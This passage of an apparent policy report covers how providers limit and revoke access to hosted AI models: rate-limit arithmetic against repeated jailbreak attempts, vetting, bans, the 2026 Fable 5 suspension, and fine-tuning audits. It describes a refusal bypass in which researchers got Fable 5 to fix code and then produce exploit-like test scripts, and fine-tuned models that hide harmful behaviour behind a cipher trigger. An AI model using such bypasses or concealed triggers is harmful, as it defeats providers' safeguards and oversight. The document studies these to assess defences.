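If the result is at least 1, it lets the request through and subtracts 1.

A customer can make at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* minutes, using up to *b* permits that were in the bucket at the start and up to *rt* that arrived since. With *b* = 100 and *r* = 10 a minute, that allows 700 requests in an hour. The capacity *b* controls bursts, so the first minute alone allows 110 requests, eleven times the refill rate. A full day allows 14,500, and this long-run limit depends mostly on *r* because the original 100 permits are a tiny part of the total.

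Providers cap requests, text and spending separately. The same bucket works for text if each request takes out one permit for every token it contains. Ansari collected the published limits on 22 May 2026:

| | Requests per minute | Text per minute |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, first tier** | 50 | 30,000 tokens of input |
| **Anthropic, fourth tier** | 4,000 | Up to 10 million tokens of input |
| **Google, isolated environment for running code** | 1,000 | |
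| **Google, service that converts text into numbers for searching** | | 5 million tokens of input |

A cap on requests alone would restrict very little, because one request can contain a short question or a whole program. On Anthropic's first tier, a customer whose requests average more than 600 tokens reaches the token limit before the request limit.

A spending cap limits how much a customer can spend in total but not how quickly they spend it, so a customer could use up a month's budget in an afternoon. It also limits the customer's bill if a program runs out of control or somebody steals the key to the account. Anthropic lets organisations set a cap for each workspace.

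### What the caps do for safety

Providers would need rate limits even if nobody misused their models, because customers share a limited number of computers. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week and then charged for it separately, apparently to ration capacity. A cap that manages capacity can rise as customers pay more, but a safety cap should depend on how dangerous the ability it limits is and how much the provider knows about the customer.

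To see what a cap might prevent, suppose that each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. An ordinary per-minute limit barely delays this attacker, since 1,000 attempts take 20 minutes at 50 requests a minute and 15 seconds at 4,000 a minute. To keep the chance of success below 10%, the provider would have to cut the customer off permanently after 105 attempts.

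Rate limits help more when the filter is already strong. Paid testers found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts against the most robust design in Anthropic's published comparison. That many attempts would take 66 hours under the first tier's rate limit, which is long enough for staff to notice, but less than an hour under the fourth tier's.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from refusals improves, so the formula underestimates the chance that later attempts succeed. It can also overestimate the chance of success from repeating the same prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and keeps sending it has a 0.1% chance of success, while one who tries 1,000 different prompts picked at random has a 63% chance.

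If every failed attempt triggers a block and the provider closes the account after 20 blocks, an attacker's chance of success falls to about 2%, unless they have other accounts. A rule this strict would be unfair to security testers and toxicologists whose work repeatedly triggers the filters. Vetting these people and giving them separate access could help, because the provider could then be quicker to suspect other users who are repeatedly blocked.

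This arithmetic shows how a cap could reduce misuse, but it is not evidence that caps have done so. Ansari judges rate limits adequate against two of twelve kinds of adversary and partly effective against four more, and places the other six outside the scope of rate limits. These ratings are judgements about the design and do not measure how much abuse any cap has prevented. A provider could measure that by giving similar accounts different caps and counting confirmed cases of abuse.

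### Twenty mechanisms and twelve adversaries

Rate limits are one of twenty mechanisms in Ansari's survey. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that reports of what it is doing are true, and seven enforce limits. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use.

In the survey, Ansari rates each mechanism against adversaries with low, medium or high resources, who may be the model's developer, the company that deploys it, a user, or someone who fine-tunes it. Ansari worked from academic papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

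Of the twenty mechanisms, thirteen rate as adequate against users with few resources, six against users with medium resources, and three against the most capable users. Against a state that deploys a model itself, none rates as adequate and seventeen rate as inadequate. Such a state can run the model in its own data centres, where the provider's accounts, filters and logs do not exist.

The three that partly work against such a state are hardware that proves what software it is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips of its own does not.

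The figure of fifteen is also less encouraging than it sounds, because a mechanism counts as deployable if the technology is in production use, even if it would not satisfy a regulator or stop a determined attacker. Product documentation describes what a control should do but rarely gives its failure rate.

Ansari assigned the readiness ratings alone, and a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when one-point differences counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they counted as disagreement. Neither figure is very reliable, because only seven mechanisms were rated twice.

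### Privacy, exclusion and the benefits

Vetted users give up more privacy than other customers. Besides showing identity documents, they may have to let the provider keep their conversations. Before October 2026, Anthropic required members of its verification programme to have data retention switched on, so a company with a no-storage agreement needed a separate workspace for work under the programme. Security testers often handle details of unfixed flaws, so their stored conversations are valuable to a thief.

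Privacy law may also restrict this kind of monitoring. Ansari argues that checking individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy law permits monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. The blogger Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting to banks' checks on their customers, since both look for unusual activity and examine high-risk customers more closely. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic does this for safety or to protect itself from lawsuits.

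Some legitimate users are denied access or lose it. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system still rejected them, and its support staff could not find out why. A user in another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, lost access one day after approval. Both cases are self-reported, and two cases are too few to tell how common such errors are. Neither user got a reason for the decision, and a freelance security researcher could lose work over one like it.

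The rules also exclude people. In August 2026 OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by late November individuals could not apply for Red. Cost is another barrier, and OpenAI has tried to lower it. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access.

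The benefits can be large. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined to escape one of its protective barriers. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. But OpenAI's own staff did this work, so it is better evidence of what the model can do than of what vetted outsiders achieve with it. SpecterOps, a security company with early access, reported that the model took less than a day to finish some tasks that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts.

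OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Vetting still seems worthwhile for abilities that a provider would otherwise refuse to everyone. Most of the privacy lost is the applicants' own, and they can decide whether the access is worth it. Vetting is harder to justify for routine work that a better filter could allow without any documents.

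### A proposal for three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules of their own programmes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators or independent institutes decide instead, using three tiers that apply to every developer:

- **Learning:** systems of deliberately limited ability for education, with anonymous use and downloadable weights.
- **Exploration:** more capable systems for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with ability.
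- **Frontier:** the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations can use, with full records and no public weights.

Four scores from 1 to 3 determine a system's tier. They rate its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest score decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore cannot move a dangerous system into the first tier by calling it educational.

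Some evidence supports taking the decision away from developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do. Tiers shared across developers would at least let customers know the rules before choosing a provider.

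The highest-score rule may be too blunt, though. Under the proposal, a system moves towards the frontier tier if it works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation. Many coding assistants sold to the public now do this, so a strict reading would restrict them to vetted organisations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are also hard to classify because they have the same weights. A regulator who judged the weights would put both in the frontier tier and end public access to Fable 5, while one who tested Fable 5 with its filters on might place it lower.

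The proposal acknowledges that it would concentrate powerful systems in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish their weights regardless. It covers how to classify systems in much more detail than how to choose between applicants. An independent researcher whom OpenAI denies access to Red would still need an institution to vouch for them, and the proposal does not explain how they would find one.

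## What can be undone after a model is deployed?

Vetting happens before a customer has done anything with a model, so some of the people who pass it will turn out to be scammers or spies. The provider of a hosted model can correct these mistakes by revoking access. It can withdraw anything from a single answer to the whole model. Narrower withdrawals usually require the provider to know more about what its users are doing or who they are.

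| What the provider withdraws | What it has to know | Who else may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | That the text is harmful | People with harmless questions that look similar |
| A feature | Which requests use it | Everyone who used it properly |
| An account | That its user broke the rules | People it bans by mistake; the owner of a stolen account |
| An organisation | Who is behind the contract | Staff who did nothing wrong |
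| A region | Where requests come from | Everyone there who obeys the block |
| A whole model | Nothing about its users | All of them |

When a filter stops an answer partway, the user keeps whatever has already appeared. Changes to a feature affect everyone at once. For example, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a day after the launch that Anthropic had dropped Fable 5's hidden limit on help with AI research.

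Anthropic has also cut off a single organisation. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the US government asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, and that Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source close to the company. Other news accounts suggested that the customer was SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Anthropic could cut off a single customer because it had a list of the organisations with access.

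### Account bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The totals alone don't show how much of this sixteenfold rise comes from more misuse, more users or better detection. They also don't show how many people were banned, because one person can open thousands of accounts.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. The 2026 reversals equal about 0.4% of the bans in the same period, but the true share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because some people who are banned by mistake will switch to another provider instead of appealing. Criminals with many accounts also have little reason to appeal,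 so the people who appeal don't represent everyone who is banned.

OpenAI (2025) reported in a threat report that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later case, in which a group in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write to victims while posing as dating partners, investment experts and police officers. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and took steps to make it harder for the group to return.

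A ban is less useful if the user can come back. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that posed as ordinary social media users to criticise American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI blocks access from China, so the groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. One group had also used ChatGPT to edit a report on running fake Facebook accounts, and the report recommended keeping backup accounts. People who plan for Facebook bans in this way will probably also plan for being banned from ChatGPT.

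Attackers can also switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use several models at different stages of their work. OpenAI found that one Chinese programme of covert online operations relied on Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, where no provider could ban the users.

The account may also belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off both the thief and the company's own software until somebody installs a new key for the company.

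### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. It had told the US government about the Fable 5 launch several times beforehand, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5's safeguards. The fullest public description of their work comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read their paper. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers took open-source programs with known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues. It refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and in several manual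 steps they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Such scripts may test a repair by trying to exploit the flaw, so the result could look like an attack.

Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

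The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and had reluctantly imposed controls after he refused.

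The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before Anthropic could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. US export rules count access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

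Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

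### Was the order warranted?

Officials had reasons for concern beyond the Amazon paper. Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from Mythos 5's hacking ability, which Anthropic had described as too dangerous for general release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. A suspension could be lifted later, but if the bypass had opened up most of that hacking ability, attackers could have been collecting dangerous answers for as long as the model stayed online, and no one could have taken those answers back.

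Some officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Such a group might use the model for hacking or train a copy on its answers. But Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspected access when they discussed the order. Such access would also be a better reason for restricting Mythos 5 than for withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

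Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order. It wrote that the flaws were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its later tests supported this, since several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. One of these was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so a US order against Fable 5 could not keep the same help from anyone able to run Kimi.

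Moussouris also thought the order was a mistake. She argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic chose to show her the paper, but she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine, though most had not read the paper.

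The new classifier worked against the technique, which weakens Anthropic's case for leaving the model as it was, but it also raised more false alarms, which supports Moussouris's warning. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, there was probably no urgent need to change the original safeguards.

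The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that Anthropic's position is contradictory, because a company can't easily describe its model as uniquely dangerous and then call a bypass harmless on the grounds that other models can do the same things. The two claims are compatible if the bypass reached only a small part of what the model can do, as Anthropic's tests suggest. Still, Anthropic's years of warnings made it easier for officials to assume the worst. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), wrote that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

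On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not justify cutting off every foreign user. Officials could have learned most of what they needed by giving the same code to GPT-5.5, which would have taken hours rather than weeks. A short pause to run that comparison would have been easier to defend. The suspicion about Chinese access might have justified more, but the government has published no evidence for it.

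### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic withdrew two models from users around the world in less than five hours, but it could not quickly withdraw them from only the people the order covered. It knew its customers' email addresses, payment details and approximate locations, none of which establishes citizenship. A provider may be unable to distinguish a German engineer in Seattle from an American one at the next desk.

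A check that missed some barred users would not have been enough. Suppose a service has a million users, an order bars 600,000 of them, and the provider can identify 95% of those. The other 30,000 would keep their access, and each could put the provider in breach of the order. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties, so shutting off everyone was the safest response.

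The partial return of Mythos 5 was more precise because the government and Anthropic were dealing with named organisations. Providers could prepare for a similar order by checking everyone's nationality in advance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig raises the need for such controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Checking everyone would mean collecting passports from an enormous number of people, nearly all of them harmless, and protecting the resulting database from theft. A provider could limit the loss of privacy by checking only customers who want uninterrupted access to its strongest models.

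### What the suspension cost customers

Customers had not caused the problem and had almost no time to prepare. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions until 22 June, but subscribers had it for only three days. Developers testing the model had to go back to GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, which The Next Web called a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software also lost access, even though the order was meant to reduce the threat from hackers.

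The end of the suspension did not undo all of its effects. The software company Cosmic moved customers' automated tasks to Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was unavailable. According to *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Cosmic restored the newer models on 1 July, but the tasks stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers switched them back. A customer who missed the announcement might have kept using the weaker model for months.

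Whether customers could recover their losses depended on their contracts. Mishcon de Reya notes that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend a service to comply with regulation, and advises firms to check what remedies, if any, they have. It also recommends planning for the loss of a model at 48 hours' notice or less. Keeping a second provider ready takes money and testing time, but a firm that had one could have kept working that Friday night with some loss of quality.

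The government's action also hurt Anthropic. In its share prospectus, the company warns investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to satisfy officials before the next launch, even if it disagrees with their arguments.

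### Microsoft's attempt to recall WizardLM-2

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted them a few hours later because they had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before a release. Microsoft moved about as fast as Anthropic did two years later, but the deletion removed only Microsoft's own copies.

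By then several people had downloaded the weights, and they re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The article concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. The hosting company OctoAI had already put WizardLM-2 on its service, and it mentioned Microsoft's withdrawal in the same post that invited people to try the model there.

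These companies and individuals may have done nothing wrong. According to the release notes on Hugging Face, two of the models were under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files. That permission is irrevocable for people who follow the licence's terms, so Microsoft had little legal basis for demanding the files back, even if it could have found everyone who had them.

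Just over five weeks after Microsoft withdrew the models to check their behaviour, someone also published an altered copy of one of them, with its tendency to refuse weakened. People were using this version, and the hosting company Featherless was still offering it in June 2026.

The practical harm was probably small, because WizardLM-2 had missed a test rather than failed one, and it was far less capable than the models of 2026. But the recall would have worked no better if the model had been dangerous. Interest in a dangerous model might even have led more people to save a copy before it disappeared.

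### Licence keys that expire

Some customers cannot use a hosted model. A hospital, for instance, might need to keep patient records on its own computers. A developer can give the hospital a program that contains the model, along with a licence key that works for a limited time.

The key is a small file that contains the customer's name, an identifier for the machine and an expiry date. The developer adds a digital signature, which it computes from these details using a secret number. The program contains a matching public number that can check a signature but cannot create one. Each time the program starts, it checks the signature, the machine and the date. If the hospital edits the date, the signature no longer matches and the program will not run. The developer can renew access by sending a new key. If it doesn't, access ends when the current key expires.

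This kind of revocation is slower than closing an account. If each key lasts *L* days and the developer decides to revoke access at a random moment in that period, the customer can keep using the model for another *L*/2 days on average and *L* days at most. With a 30-day key, the average delay is 15 days. A one-day key cuts the average to 12 hours, but a hospital that loses its internet connection for a weekend could lose access to the model.

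The larger weakness is that the customer controls the computer. A dishonest customer can set the clock back, alter the program to skip the check, or copy the weights out of memory while the model is running. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the weights and using hardware that unlocks them only for an unaltered program. But once somebody has extracted an unencrypted copy of the weights, the expiry date no longer prevents that copy from being used.

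Licence keys are therefore most useful with customers who want to stay within the law, such as hospitals and banks. They help when a contract ends or when a developer finds a fault and wants customers to move to a newer version. They could not have helped Microsoft, because people could run the published weights with other software that did not require a key.

### What a provider cannot take back

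Users can save a model's answers outside the provider's computers, even if the model itself has never left them. Anthropic lets people with banned consumer accounts log in to export their data, according to its help page on Anthropic warnings and appeals. This is fair to someone who needs their own work back, and forbidding it would be pointless because they could have copied the text earlier.

Some of a model's answers are used to do harm before anyone notices. In one attack described in Anthropic's September threat report, criminals used a single stolen login token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and closing the thieves' accounts could not get the data back.

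A ban is more effective against work that depends on continued help. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware and to rewrite any program that was detected. Without Claude, the group would have to find another model or do the rewriting itself. Its existing malware would still run, but Claude would no longer supply a new version once defenders learned to recognise the old one.

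Providers can sometimes limit the harm from old answers by telling others about them. If a provider sees in its logs that a user found a flaw in a program with the model's help, it can warn the program's maintainers, and the answer becomes much less useful once they fix the flaw and users install the update. Anthropic and OpenAI both share information from their investigations with authorities and other companies. Providers need to have kept the logs to do this, so the 30-day record that some of Anthropic's customers dislike also helps Anthropic limit the harm from answers it can't take back.

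Providers have no such repair for a model that someone else has trained on their model's answers. They ban accounts caught collecting answers for distillation, which limits how much training material those accounts can gather. But the resulting model runs on someone else's computers and keeps working after the accounts close. In the eight months that Anthropic's September report covers, the only case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation. If the China-linked group that worried the White House had been collecting answers from Mythos, the June order could have stopped it from getting more through Anthropic, but could not have removed what a model trained on those answers had already learned.

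## How can customers and researchers change or inspect a model they do not hold?

Most people who want a hosted model to behave differently don't want to copy it. An insurer may want claims sorted into its own categories, and a newspaper in Kashmir may want better Kashmiri. The provider can meet both requests without handing over the weights. It can let the customer configure the model, which means giving it instructions, documents or tools without changing its weights. Or it can modify the model for the customer, which means changing the weights.

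### Instructions or new weights

*Structured access* describes an early example of configuration with GPT-3. The maker of a maths tutor puts each pupil's question into a template that starts with sample questions and answers. One sample question is about a presidential election, and its answer is that the tutor only deals with mathematics. The maker hopes the model will continue the pattern. Someone else could build a chemistry tutor on the same weights with a different template.

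AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends giving the model instructions if customers want a better tone or format. If the model lacks knowledge of the customer's field, AWS suggests retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages in the customer's documents and adds them to the request. It recommends fine-tuning for customers who need the model to behave in a new way consistently.

A provider can supervise configuration more easily than changes to a model's weights because a template is ordinary text. Shevlane notes that OpenAI could in theory notice if the tutor's maker dropped the restriction to mathematics. Nobody can tell by reading changed weights whether a model has learned to sort claims or to stop refusing. Configuration can still be risky, since a model connected to a company's email can do more damage than one that only chats, but the customer or the provider can remove the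 connection.

### From uploaded examples to a working model

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the customer wants. The insurer might upload 2,000 old claims with the right category for each. Because the customer contributes only this data, *SLDR* (2026), a paper on defending such services, assumes that an attacker can choose the training examples but cannot see the weights.

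The provider screens the file before training. On Microsoft's service, the job fails if the check finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets a message that lists the categories, such as violence or self-harm, and does not pay for the failed job.

During training, the model calculates a probability for each token of the answer that the customer wants. The training software adds these up as

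L = −Σ log P(wanted token)

The total, L, is small when the model gives the wanted answer a high probability. The software changes the weights slightly to lower L, then repeats this with more examples. Google Cloud describes the process as minimising the difference between the model's predictions and the customer's labels.

Shifting all the weights produces a second model as large as the original. A cheaper method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers. For a table W, LoRA uses

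W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner tables that the software multiplies together. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B only 8 columns wide and A only 8 rows high, the add-on contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The host can keep one copy of the original for everyone and load the insurer's add-on when the insurer sends a request. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* notes that LoRA costs less and needs less data, but that adjusting all the weights can give better results.

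Some services also sell reinforcement fine-tuning. The customer supplies tasks and a way to grade the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it, then hosts it behind the usual filters and account checks.

Customers benefit from fine-tuning partly because it trains into the weights behaviour they would otherwise have to describe in every request. The recruitment site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations. According to OpenAI, this let Indeed cut the text it sent with each request by 80% and go from under one million messages a month to about 20 million.

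The provider keeps the weights, the logs and the power to withdraw the model. Customers have to share their training data with the provider and cannot move the tuned model to another host. They can also lose the tuned model without having done anything wrong, because it usually becomes unavailable when the provider retires the original.

### What customers can still tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. Since 2 July, it has also turned away those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with any models customers have tuned from them. Someone who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally have eight days to use the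 result, though OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to run it for longer.

Few models were available for fine-tuning when OpenAI announced the closure. Customers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only the GPT-4.1 family and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini. One asked whether the money spent on a tuned model had been wasted. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its timetable, but a customer in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that it was to save money.

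Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models and has kept more of them open to fine-tuning. It let existing customers keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). In May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview but kept access restricted.

Google recently expanded the fine-tuning it offers. Fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The entries for the stronger Gemini 4 models, which went on sale that month, do not mention tuning. Google has restricted tuning of newer models before. In June, a user asked Google for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in a forum post titled *Allowlist request*, because only the older 2.5 models appeared in the menu.

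Anthropic offered much less. In 2024 it let customers tune Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model at the time, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic promoted this in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* as a way to improve accuracy on specialised tasks. Haiku is the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could tune it in only one region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS stopped new tuning jobs there on 10 March 2026 and retired the model on 10 September. This appears to leave no Claude model that customers can tune through Bedrock.

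The same Bedrock list contains seven of Meta's Llama models, and AWS had closed all seven to new tuning jobs too by the end of September. But a Llama customer can download the weights and train them again elsewhere with the same training file. Other managed services also support open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and DeepSeek models. A former Haiku customer can reuse the training file only on a different model.

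### Screening the data and auditing the result

Fine-tuning through such services has weakened models' safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. Providers can check the training data, intervene during training or examine the finished model.

Checking training examples one by one produces both false alarms and misses. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers complained that OpenAI was rejecting harmless files as unsafe without explaining why. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a model that failed OpenAI's safety tests even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, so at least some of these rejections were probably OpenAI's mistake. The check also misses some harmful datasets, because examples that each look innocent can together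 weaken a model's refusals.

*DataShield* (2026) looks for ordinary examples that would make a model less safe, so that the provider can remove them before training. *Antibody* (2026) reduces the influence of harmful examples on weight updates during training. *SLDR* looks for the layers that matter most for refusals by scaling each layer's weights in turn and checking how often the model refuses. It then uses harmful requests paired with safe answers to restore the model's safety. *Antibody* and *SLDR* work only if the provider controls the weights, so they can't protect a model that customers train on their own hardware.

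*CANARY* (2026) searches inside the finished model for signs of harmful training. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. The paper reports that this reveals contamination at levels far too low to detect with a classifier that uses only the model's answers. However, all the training data was synthetic medical advice, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other subjects.

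Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report the most informative test of an audit in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a training file, the original model and the tuned model, and asked it to score the risk from 0 to 10. It could use tools and take as many steps as it needed. The test covered five harmless fine-tunes and eight designed to weaken safeguards. Every example in the eight harmful files looked innocent by itself. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools.

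A provider has to choose the score at which it will block a model. The table shows how many audits of harmful models reached that score, depending on how many false alarms the provider accepts.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
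| The training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The file, its own questions and a version of the test adapted to the file | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the file and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test missed most of the harmful models because many of them misbehaved only when someone phrased a request in a particular way. The auditor found clues about the phrasing in the training file. For instance, it worked out that one model had learned a cipher, then caught that model by asking it a harmful question in the cipher.

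The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks. There were only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm. If the provider accepts no false alarms, the detection rate is 6.2% with every tool and 45.3% with the simpler set in the row above. A provider choosing today would probably do better with the simpler set. Some of the false alarms may also be useful, because the auditor found real weaknesses that harmless training had caused by accident.

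Even at the headline rate, the auditor would flag too many harmless jobs to justify automatic bans. If a host received 10,000 training jobs, ten of them malicious, the auditor would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones. Staff could review that many jobs, whereas a filter on ordinary requests would produce too many false alarms to review. A customer trains a model once and may then use it millions of times, so a provider can spend much more on checking each training job than on checking each request.

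### Does guarding the weights miss the real weakness?

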